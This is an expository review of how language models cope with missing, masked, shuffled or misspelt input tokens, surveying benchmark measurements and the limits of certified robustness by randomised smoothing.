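# Missing and corrupted input tokens in language models, and the limits of certification by randomised smoothing

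## Background: damaged text, and what a robustness guarantee says

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict, classify or produce text. Its input is often damaged because people mistype words and speech recognisers omit words or get them wrong. Researchers also damage text on purpose. They remove a word to measure how much a model's answer depended on it. In randomised smoothing, a technique for making a classifier provably stable, they damage the same text at random many times and take the most common answer. Both uses run into the same difficulty, which is that most language models were trained on whole text and have seen little text with pieces missing.

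### Tokens and two kinds of training

A language model reads text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokeniser, first splits the text into these tokens. One common method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary from statistics of the training text, so common words tend to get their own token while rare ones are split into pieces. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) adopts a variant that starts from bytes, has about 50,000 units, and can encode any input without an "unknown" token. A garbled word therefore always reaches the model, but in unfamiliar pieces.

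Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained Google's BERT to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with the symbol [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. A hundred tokens therefore contained about twelve masks and one or two random tokens. They did not use [MASK] every time because it never appears in fine-tuning, the further training on a particular task, and they wanted to reduce this mismatch. RoBERTa, Facebook's retraining of the same design, kept the objective but chose new tokens to mask each time a passage was repeated. The original BERT code had prepared ten masked versions of each passage for forty passes through the data, so each version was used four times.

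Most large language models learn another way. They read from left to right and predict the next token, and their training loss, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it out, is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average surprise at each token given all the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens are always the real ones. Nothing in this procedure puts a placeholder in the middle of a sentence and asks the model to carry on regardless.

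Some language models are trained on text with missing tokens. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) describe today's models as "predominantly" next-token models, but their own iLLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, is a masked diffusion model. For each training passage, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 1, mask each token with that probability, and train the model to restore the masked tokens, so it trains on text ranging from nearly whole to nearly blank. Its base version averages 63.9 across eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an older next-token model of similar size. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled diffusion language models up to 100 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues also built a masked diffusion model, partly because masking gives it a trained representation of "no information at this position", which next-token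 models lack.

### Ways to remove or spoil a word

Our example is the sentence "the film was not good", and we assume for simplicity that each word is one token. Below are six things that can happen to "not", with what each type of model was exposed to in its general training, before any fine-tuning.

| Damage | Result | BERT and RoBERTa | Next-token models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the film was good | Not deliberately | Not deliberately |
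| Mask symbol | the film was [MASK] good | Yes, about 12 tokens in 100 | No |
| Filler string | the film was UNKWORDS good | No | No |
| Blocked attention | five positions, the fourth unreadable | No | No; only later tokens are hidden |
| Random replacement | the film was harbour good | Yes, 1 or 2 tokens in 100 | Not deliberately |
| Typing error | the film was nto good | Only as the training text had them | Only as the training text had them |

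*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) uses the filler string in place of words when testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a next-token model, on medical questions. Attention is the mechanism by which each position in the network draws on the others. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) blocks it for the removed word, so that no other position can use that word. "Good" then stays in fifth place, whereas deletion moves it up to fourth and gives the model a shorter text with no sign that anything is missing.

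An input is out of distribution for a model when it does not come from the distribution of the model's training data or, if the model has been fine-tuned, of its fine-tuning data. [MASK], for example, was common in BERT's pre-training inputs but not used in Llama's. It can be out of distribution even for BERT after fine-tuning, as Hase and colleagues show with a thought experiment. Suppose we fine-tune BERT to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, then replace the input word with [MASK]. The fine-tuning data contain no such case, so the answer depends largely on arbitrary factors such as training settings, and very little on anything the model learned about sentiment.

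Deletion is less clear-cut. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, warn that removing tokens outright may push a text outside the training distribution. That seems right for most deletions, such as cutting "the film was not good" to "the was not good". But cutting it to "the film was good" leaves ordinary English that has lost information, and training on damaged text would not recover the missing "not". Damage can therefore lower accuracy in two ways, by removing information and by leaving unusual text. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in predictions caused by the way tokens are removed.

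The effect of hiding text can depend heavily on how it is hidden. *OmniTrace* (2026), a study of which inputs a model's output came from, compared two ways of hiding a random text passage. Hiding it behind blank tokens lowered the output's log-probability by 0.03 nats (units of log-probability) per token, which reduces a token's probability by about 3%. Giving every token in the passage the same averaged embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network) lowered it by 1.70 nats per token, whatever the passage was, which cuts a token's probability to less than a fifth. A test using the averaged embedding would therefore have measured mostly the effect of the replacement, rather than the effect of losing the passage.

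Typing errors harm language models partly by changing how the tokeniser splits words. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers slips to a neighbouring key ("reason" to "reaspn") and swapped letters ("problem" to "porblem"), either of which can break a familiar word into rare fragments. Smaller changes can also do this. Those generated for testing by the service *perturber* (2026) include odd capitals ("hELLo"), dropped apostrophes and edits that a human reader cannot see but that add tokens in the middle of words.

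### Random damage and chosen damage

So far the damage has been accidental, but an adversary could choose which word to delete. Suppose a classifier labels a five-word film review "negative" and keeps that label when any single word is deleted, unless the word is "not". If the word is chosen at random, the classifier keeps its label 80% of the time on average. An adversary can change the label every time by deleting "not", so the worst-case rate is zero.

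Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate a system's average performance, but that no such shortcut exists for its worst case. For example, if a system fails once in a billion times, a test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system will almost always look the same as one that never fails. Exhaustive testing is also impractical for all but the smallest changes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a five-token sentence has about 250,000 variants with one token substituted and about 25 billion with two.

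High average accuracy on attacked inputs is also not enough to establish robustness. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that an image classifier's 90% accuracy under attack doesn't show which inputs are easiest to break or how little it takes to break them.

A worst case is meaningful only once we specify what the adversary may do. Carlini and colleagues call this specification the threat model, and it covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows the whole defence. The defence may still draw fresh random numbers that the attacker cannot predict, and randomised smoothing relies on this. Capabilities usually take the form of a limit on how much the attacker may change the text. Such a limit is based on the assumption that small changes leave the right answer the same, which is questionable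 for text. Removing "not" from the example sentence makes it a favourable review, so a classifier that switches to "positive" is arguably correct.

### Counting edits

Two measures of distance between texts are common. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

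Change "film" to "movie" and both distances are 1. Now insert a word instead, to get "the new film was not good". The edit distance is again 1. The Hamming distance is strictly undefined, since the lengths differ, and comparing position by position gives a poor picture of what happened:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the | film | was | not | good | |
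| After insertion | the | new | film | was | not | good |

The two texts differ at every position after the first, so a guarantee that allows any two substitutions does not cover this one harmless adjective. For this reason, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) set out in *CERT-ED* to certify edit distance for text.

The meaning of a limit on edits also depends on how tokens are defined. Huang and colleagues count edits to words separated by spaces, however the model's tokeniser splits them, so typing "nto" for "not" is one substitution. In the model's tokens, the same typo could be a substitution plus one or two insertions, so the same numerical limit would rule out different attacks.

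### Voting over damaged copies

Randomised smoothing starts with an existing model, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the text, deletes or masks different words at random in each, runs the base classifier on every copy, and returns the most frequent answer. For the film review, the base classifier may answer "positive" on copies that have lost "not", but it answers "negative" on those that keep "not good". The clean vote share is the probability that the base classifier gives the winning answer on a randomly damaged copy of the unattacked text. A theorem uses this share and the rate of damage to give the certified radius, the largest number of edits for which the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same.

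In a spam-filtering example from Huang and colleagues, a smoothed classifier labels an email as spam with a certified radius of 3. An attack program had disguised the same email from an unprotected model by inserting two words. Two insertions are within the certified radius, so we know without testing that the disguise cannot work on the smoothed classifier.

The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier's answer on one text, and does not cover the base classifier. It describes how stable that answer is, so it is useful only if the answer is also correct. A classifier that labelled every message "spam" would get a unanimous vote each time but be wrong about all legitimate mail. Because the vote share can only be estimated by sampling copies of the text, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance.

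The certified radius depends on how well the base classifier handles damaged text. If it classifies intact reviews almost perfectly but is close to guessing once half the words are masked, the vote splits nearly evenly and the radius is zero. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues delete 80%, 90% or 95% of the words, which is far heavier damage than anything in BERT's training. At 80%, an average copy of the film review has one word left. Longer texts are less affected because they tend to be repetitive, and Huang and colleagues also fine-tune the base classifier on damaged copies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, point out that users of large language models often can't do this fine-tuning, because they may lack access to the parameters or the money to retrain them. Without it, they argue, the radius tends to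 be small, since such models never learned to handle random masks.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Testing a model on randomly damaged text estimates its average performance. The estimate is useful for predicting how the model will handle accidental damage similar to the test, but it is almost no use for predicting how it will handle an attacker who chooses the damage.

An attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If an attacker who may change two words flips 30 correct answers out of 100, accuracy under the worst two-word changes is at most 70%. It may be much lower, because the attack can miss harmful changes that exist. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that the gap between accuracy under attack and true worst-case accuracy can be especially wide for defences that randomise their input, since the randomness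 hampers the attacker's search without necessarily removing the vulnerabilities.

A proof gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. If it covers 45 of the same 100 texts for two-word changes, worst-case accuracy under those changes is at least 45%, whatever attack is used. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes attacks and proofs as approaching the true figure from opposite sides. In this invented case, the true figure lies between 45% and 70%, and the 25 texts in between are undecided. A better attack might succeed on them, or a tighter proof might show that they are robust. The exact figure can be computed for small networks, but the problem is NP-complete and in practice intractable for networks the size of a language model.

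The two bounds must not cross, because a valid counterexample inside a certified radius contradicts the guarantee, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* notes. Unless it resulted from the small chance of error that the sampling allows, such a counterexample would mean a fault in the proof, its assumptions or the code that computes the radius.

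## Measurements: how much accuracy is lost when tokens are deleted or misspelt

### Deleting a single token

Deleting one token can leave a model's accuracy unchanged or eliminate it, and it is hard to tell in advance which will happen. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, measured this on CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A typical question describes which variables influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks whether one event makes another more likely. They ran each question 100 times on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to see how often the model answered correctly. They then ran it another 100 times with one token removed, and repeated this for every token.

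GPT-5.2 answered one of these questions correctly every time. When the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working", its accuracy fell to about 0%, although the word has no bearing on the calculation. A second question was almost identical apart from its variable names, but the model answered it correctly only 8% of the time with the text intact. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was consistently wrong. Removing any one of many different tokens made it almost always right. With 100 runs each, changes this large can't be due to chance.

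These are striking cases from one type of question and shouldn't be read as typical. GPT-5.2 also seems to have run without its reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. It scores 74.9% on this type of question without reasoning and 99.1% with a medium amount. One token may be less likely to change the answers of a model that gets nearly everything right, but the experiment doesn't test that.

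Clarke and colleagues also removed much larger pieces of text, with much less effect. Every question begins with background conditions and a description of the causal structure, which a formal derivation needs. Without them, five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. They then removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, and the models still scored 11 to 21 points better than guessing. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% on intact questions using only surface features such as their length and the first two probabilities.

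Clarke and colleagues conclude that the language models were probably relying on patterns in how CLadder words its questions, which they may have learned from copies of the data in their training text. If so, the models lost little accuracy because they had hardly been using the missing text. In every measurement below, a small loss of accuracy may likewise mean either that the model could work without the damaged text or that the benchmark never required it.

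### Deleting most of a prompt

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the "hard-working" result. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) recorded how the open model Pythia-6.9B continued 208 Wikipedia passages, averaging 39 tokens each. They then deleted tokens one at a time, keeping only deletions that left the continuation exactly the same, until every further deletion changed it. On average they could remove 61% of the tokens, and what remained often read like a telegram. The last token of the passage almost always had to stay. Five other models, none larger than 12 billion parameters, gave similar results.

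The two findings are compatible because pruning searches for harmless deletions. There are about 25 billion ways to choose 24 tokens out of 39, and the procedure finds one that leaves the output unchanged after trying fewer than 700 shortened prompts. This is very little evidence about the effect of the other deletions. Pruning also ends, by construction, with a prompt of about 15 tokens in which removing any single token would change the output. A text can therefore contain many removable tokens as well as some that the output depends on.

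How much accuracy is lost depends on how the deleted tokens are chosen. Pruning shows the best case, and trying every token, as Clarke and colleagues did, shows the worst case for one deletion. Random deletion gives the average, which lies between them. None of these three figures can be calculated from the other two.

The success criteria differ too. Rakotonirina and colleagues required the same continuation, whether or not it was true or sensible, while Clarke and colleagues required the right answer. A continuation of about eight tokens, such as the end of an encyclopaedia sentence, may depend mostly on the few words before it, but a probability question can depend on a number anywhere in the text.

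### Raising the deletion rate step by step

Measuring how the average loss grows requires deleting tokens at random and raising the rate in steps. Zou, Tong and Li (2026) came close to this in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, though their aim was to save space. They deleted words from about 200 excerpts of BBC news and asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rebuild the originals. One of their methods groups words by whether they are common, moderately common or rare, and deletes at random within each group in proportion to its share of the text. This is nearly the same as deleting words at random, except that it spares numerals and punctuation.

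| Share of text deleted | Names recovered | Word overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 0.92 |
| 30% | 85% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.66 |
| 70% | 54% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 27% | 0.19 |

The middle column is the share of names in the original (of people, places and the like) that also appear in the reconstruction. The right-hand column is ROUGE-L, which is 1 when the two texts have the same words in the same order. Both fall gradually, though faster at the highest rates. With half the text gone, 72% of the names still appear in the reconstruction, some because they survived and others because Gemini inferred them. Gemini can also infer wrongly, as in one reconstruction where "general election" became "general Kennedy". The BBC articles may have been in Gemini's training data, which would make these figures somewhat too high.

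Deleting characters at regular intervals gives a different curve. Zou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured similarity in meaning with BERTScore. The score was 0.99 with 10% of the characters deleted, 0.97 with 30%, 0.87 with 50% and 0.86 with 90%, so about three quarters of the drop falls between 30% and 50%. Presumably most words stay recognisable up to some point and then become unrecognisable at about the same time, whereas deleting whole words leaves the others intact.

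Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, measured how accurately models answer questions when the text is damaged, rather than how well they rebuild it. They damaged between 10% and 100% of the text of up to 500 questions per task and tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. They deleted words, replaced them with function words such as "of", shuffled the letters inside them, or added irrelevant sentences. Accuracy fell steadily as the rate of damage rose. Deletion and replacement did the most harm, followed by shuffled letters and then irrelevant sentences. That order makes sense if lost information is the main problem, since a word with its inner letters shuffled can often still be read.

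Accuracy fell more on reading comprehension than on multiple-choice questions about science or everyday knowledge, partly because of how the tests were designed. Garg and Beck left the multiple-choice answer options intact, so a model could still pick the most plausible one even when the entire question was deleted. In reading comprehension, they left the answer intact but damaged the question and the surrounding passage, so the model had little to indicate which words to copy.

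Lost information can't be the whole explanation. Garg and Beck also trained a very small model, with 4 million parameters, on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Its accuracy fell to 50% when they overwrote about 40% of the numbers. In the simplest of these sequences, any two neighbouring numbers reveal the rule, and the researchers always left the last number in place, so the correct answer could still be worked out. The overwritten numbers must have been misleading the model. Models can learn to tolerate much more damage than this. In an extreme example, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on text with 80% or more of its words deleted.

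### Finding what is missing

Unlike a misspelt word, a deleted word leaves no visible trace. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find deletions when they also have the complete text. Each model received a document, followed by a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub, and the whole input averaged 5,000 tokens. The score, F1, is high only if a model lists most of the missing lines and few others.

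The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking mode on, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on the number sequences but only 30.9% on the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%, also with thinking on, and the open model Mixtral-8x7B averaged 14.7%. A simple program that compares the two versions line by line could do the task perfectly. The models were much better at finding additions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, the three models they tried found the inserted lines with an F1 of nearly 99.5%.

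Marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without thinking) from 66.9% to 83.3% and that of Llama-4-Maverick from 40.2% to 62.1%. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention works by looking up positions in the text, and a deletion leaves no position to look up. That may be right, but a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause of the difficulty. Either way, the result shows that masking and deletion differ in practice, because a mask shows that something is missing and where.

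Longer inputs made the task harder, mainly for poems. Across three models, length accounted for 55% of the variation in scores on poems, 19% on number sequences and 8% on code. Fu and colleagues also varied the omission rate between 0 and 50%, and the models did worse when fewer lines were missing. They suggest that a high rate produces runs of consecutive missing lines, which a model can copy out without interruption.

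Some of this could come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model finds every missing line but always lists five lines that were not missing. Its F1 is 95% if 50 lines were missing but 67% if only five were, even though it makes five mistakes in both cases.

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can compare two versions of a text, and people who receive a damaged message rarely have the original. There is some evidence that models' internal states reflect damage even without the original. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier on the internal states of their five models, and it could tell damaged prompts from undamaged ones almost perfectly, even in the earliest layers. However, the models don't necessarily use this information.

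### Misspelt words

Typing errors are the best-studied kind of damage to input text. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that simulates these errors in 12 languages. It replaces a character with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a character, or swaps two characters typed with different hands. It is more likely to alter longer words, where people also make more mistakes, and it leaves numbers unchanged. They tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, at rates of 10, 40 and 70 errors per 100 words.

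At the 10% rate, the Qwen models' accuracy hardly changed on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On reading comprehension, accuracy fell from just over 50% to about 45%. On grade-school mathematics, it fell from about 40% with clean text to about 27% at the 70% rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring reasoning are more vulnerable than classification.

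That conclusion is less secure at high error rates, because a model that guesses gets a third of the inference questions right but almost none of the mathematics. Zhao and colleagues give exact figures for one model, Gemma-3-4B, in four languages. As the error rate rose from 10% to 70%, its accuracy fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on inference and from 53.8% to 38.8% on mathematics. The drop on mathematics is slightly larger in percentage points, but the model lost over half of its advantage over guessing on inference and only 28% on mathematics. Accuracy on inference falls by fewer points partly because it starts closer to the level of guessing.

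*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports much larger losses from damage that looks lighter. Its main tests cover four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, with one character changed in each affected word. Most people could read the altered text without much trouble. With 30% of the words affected, average accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 69% to 19% when the errors were neighbouring-key typos, and to 11% when they were swapped letters. On a two-choice test of physical common sense, the four models' scores fell from between 69% and 89% on clean text to between 45% and 54%, no better than guessing.

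Qwen lost 13 points at a 70% rate of typing errors in Zhao and colleagues' study, while similar models lost 50 or more at a 30% rate in *Lexical Perturbations*. The treatment of numbers probably explains a large part of the difference, since Zhao and colleagues protected them and *Lexical Perturbations* did not. Among mathematics problems that the models in *Lexical Perturbations* had solved with clean text, they failed 77% when swapped letters affected a numeral, compared with 33% when they didn't.

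Some of those mistakes can hardly be blamed on the model. If an error changes "48 apples" to "84 apples", a model can solve the altered problem correctly and still be marked wrong, because the information needed for the expected answer is gone. The 33% is the better measure of how far unusual spelling confuses a model, and it is still a lot for errors in a tenth of the words.

Accuracy also depends on how the errors are made. At the 70% rate, Gemma-3-4B scored 38.8% on mathematics with the imitation typing errors, but 12.0% when a simpler program made the same kinds of edit without regard to the keyboard. It scored 16.4% with errors taken from Wikipedia's editing history, although some of those change the meaning. Zhao and colleagues think that models cope better with realistic errors because they have met them in training. The Wikipedia result doesn't fit that explanation very well, and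 it suggests that their program for imitating typing errors may be rather gentle. *Lexical Perturbations* used errors that were too harsh in its test on Chinese school mathematics, where Llama-3.3-70B lost 30 points at the 10% rate. It replaced characters with their neighbours in the Unicode table, but hardly anyone mistypes Chinese that way because most people type it phonetically.

Accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to accuracy on misspelt text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 open models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean requests, at 71.8%, but it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typing errors as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did. Among the 28 models that performed reasonably on clean requests, swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by only 2.2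 points on average, and removing punctuation barely lowered it. These figures come from 500 requests, randomly corrupted only once, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

Accuracy usually falls as errors become more frequent, but individual models don't always decline steadily. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested three models on legal questions as people without lawyers might write them, with an error in every fourth, third or second word. All three models lost accuracy overall, but some did not get steadily worse as the errors became more frequent, and the differences between models may have been large enough to change their ranking.

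### Scrambled order and unfamiliar tokens

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) took reasoning that three large open models had written while solving problems and scrambled the word order, keeping all the words. They then gave each model its own scrambled reasoning and made it finish the sentence "Thus, the answer is". The percentages below are for the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, with ten pieces of reasoning per problem.

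| Reasoning text | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| Words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| No reasoning text | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Two of the models did as well with the words of the reasoning in random order as with the original. The reasoning had usually reached an answer already, and every AIME answer is a whole number, which shuffling the words leaves intact. The models therefore only had to pick out the right number, which is much easier than solving the problem. Accuracy fell to zero when Chen and colleagues masked every digit, but rose by 4.7 points when they masked every letter.

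The results were very different for programming problems, where the answer is itself a sequence. Shuffling the words lowered OLMo's accuracy from 55.9% to 0.3% and DeepSeek's from 63.5% to 27.2%. Even shuffling whole lines lowered OLMo's accuracy by nearly ten points, so Chen and colleagues' summary that line order hardly matters in any of their three domains is too strong.

Shuffling tokens does much more harm than shuffling words because it breaks words and numbers into pieces and scatters them. Typing errors also break words into pieces, though the pieces stay together, and the harm seems to depend on which pieces result. *Lexical Perturbations* compares several kinds of error on Llama-3.3-70B, which solved 95% of 100 grade-school mathematics problems with clean text. Accuracy was 94% when simulated speech-recognition errors replaced 20% of the words with others that sound the same, and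 93% with simulated scanning errors, which confuse characters that look alike. Swapping letters in only 10% of the words reduced it to 79%.

By the study's measure, the scanning errors broke up the text about three times as much as the swapped letters did, so the number of pieces can't explain the damage. The explanation in *Lexical Perturbations* is that scanning errors produce pieces that models know from training, while swapped letters produce unfamiliar ones. That is plausible, but none of these tests splits a correctly spelt word in an unusual way, so they can't fully separate the effect of tokenisation from that of spelling. With only 100 problems, the losses of one or two points could also be due to chance.

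### Larger and newer models

Larger models usually lose less accuracy, but they still lose some. Zhao and colleagues found that with errors at the 10% rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. For the OLMo models, the losses were 9.5% and 4.3%. The Qwen models showed no such trend. The smallest and largest both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. In the same study, extra training to follow instructions raised scores on clean text but didn't make the models more tolerant of errors.

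The largest of those models has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Lexical Perturbations* goes further up the scale, with average accuracy on its four benchmarks when errors affect 10% of the words:

| Model | Clean text | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
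| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

OpenAI's models lose less accuracy than the small open ones when letters are swapped, and generally less when the typist hits a wrong key. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning on than with it off (last row), even though reasoning gives the model a chance to work out what the writer meant. It lost 14.7 points to wrong keys with reasoning and 9.3 without. On grade-school mathematics with swapped letters, it lost 23 points with reasoning and 15 without. *Lexical Perturbations* suggests that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading forward instead of correcting it.

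That explanation is untested, and the evidence for the finding is weak. The tests on OpenAI's models used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the loss on any one benchmark could easily be ten points higher or lower. Even over all 400 questions, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two modes about one time in twenty. The tests do show that a strong model could still lose around a tenth of its accuracy to ordinary-looking typing errors in 2026, but GPT-5.4 is no longer new, so they can't show how much the best models lose now.

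There is less evidence on how deletion affects the largest models. Garg and Beck tested models only up to 32 billion parameters. Clarke and colleagues tested frontier models, but deleted single tokens or whole parts of a question rather than a rising share of random words. Zou and colleagues raised the deletion rate in steps on commercial models, but measured how well the models restored the text, not whether they could still answer questions about it.

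### Why random damage says little about an adversary

A model can answer a question correctly after most random deletions and still fail whenever an adversary picks the word to delete, as with the film review in the previous section. The "hard-working" question may be a real example. Clarke and colleagues tried deleting each of its tokens in turn and found the worst case for a single deletion, within the precision that 100 runs per token allow. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical with more deletions, because a 60-token question has about 5.5 million possible sets of five deletions, and each would need its own 100 runs.

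The typing-error studies search far less than that. *Lexical Perturbations* averages over three random draws for its main results, and the comparison of 41 models uses one. There are over two million ways to choose which five words to damage in a 50-word question, without counting the choice of which letters to change. An adversary would pick the numerals, because 77% of problems go wrong when one of them is hit, and would then try different errors until the answer changed.

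## Interventions on models: what causes the loss and what reduces it

Damage to the input can reduce a model's accuracy for four reasons. It may remove information that the answer depends on. It may introduce a placeholder, such as [MASK], that did not appear in the model's training. It may break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. It may also remove tokens or positions where the model stores information about the rest of the text, even if a human reader would hardly miss them.

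An accuracy score can't separate these causes, because each of them lowers it. To tell them apart, researchers switch off parts of a network to see whether accuracy falls further, or try a repair that addresses only one cause. For example, retraining can't put a deleted word back, so any accuracy it restores was lost for some reason other than missing information.

### Lost information

Garg and Beck ran this test on their small model of number sequences. They trained it further on sequences with half the numbers damaged, and the damage rate at which its accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 40% to 90%. This training did not restore the missing numbers, which means that something other than their absence caused many of the original model's failures between those two rates.

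The extra training lowered accuracy on clean sequences only slightly, from 99.9% to 99.7%. Heavier damage during training lowered it further, to 92.2% at a rate of 70% and 60.0% at 90%, and produced a smaller gain in tolerance. The loss of accuracy on clean sequences matters less in randomised smoothing, where the base classifier receives only damaged copies.

Garg and Beck also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on damaged text. The model generally became more tolerant of damage, most clearly on reading comprehension and when they deleted, replaced or misspelt words. The gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller, and no single rate of damage during training was best for everything.

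With ordinary text, nobody knows how accurate a model could be using only the surviving words, so we can't say how much of the lost accuracy is due to missing information. The one exception is when every token is masked. Only the length of the text is then left, and the best policy is usually to give the most common answer every time.

### Unfamiliar placeholders

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) masked every token and found that RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always giving the most common answer. Always giving that answer requires no information from the text, so missing information can't explain the shortfall. RoBERTa's pretraining never masked anything close to 100% of a text.

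In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) traced how a classifier's answer changed as they replaced more of the words in a phrase from a positive film review with [UNK], the symbol for an unknown token. They started with the words that had most influenced the classifier.

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1% |
| The [UNK] images and solemn words | 97.6% |
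| The [UNK] [UNK] and solemn words | 96.4% |
| The [UNK] [UNK] and [UNK] words | 71.7% |
| [UNK] [UNK] [UNK] and [UNK] words | 86.0% |
| [UNK] [UNK] [UNK] [UNK] [UNK] words | 94.8% |

The classifier became more confident between the fourth row and the last, although the text contained less and less information about the film. The placeholder isn't the only cause, because deleting the words outright gave nearly the same final result, with 94.6% confidence when only the word "words" remained. The classifier may give an arbitrary answer to any text this short and odd.

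The effect of masking words also depends on the model. Crothers and colleagues compared a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier that were almost equally good at recognising toxic comments on Wikipedia. They masked the most influential words of each comment one after another. BERT's classification changed at some point for 91% of the comments and RoBERTa's for only 14%, a difference that their scores on clean text would not have predicted. RoBERTa's behaviour is arguably better, since over 90% of the comments were harmless and removing words rarely makes a harmless comment toxic.

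Crothers and colleagues averaged the hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer, over the whole text in the second-to-last layer. Masking two influential words moved this average far from anything in the original data for film reviews, with a mean length of 12 tokens, but two masks made little difference for the Wikipedia comments, with a mean length of 97.

Part of that contrast arises because two masks make up a sixth of the shorter texts but a fiftieth of the longer ones. The average should also move when a review loses its two most telling words. They judged the distance largely from two-dimensional maps, which distort distances, but the angle between the averages, a direct measure, also grew with masking in all four datasets. The drift is good evidence that masked texts are unusual inputs for the network, but it doesn't show how many errors result.

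Madsen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on masked text, so that masks became familiar. They left half of each batch intact. For each example in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of its tokens. They validated on both masked and unmasked copies of the validation data. Across 16 classification datasets, masked fine-tuning didn't lower accuracy on intact text, and when every token was masked, the models now did about as well as always giving the most common answer. Masked fine-tuning took roughly twice as many passes through the data as ordinary fine-tuning.

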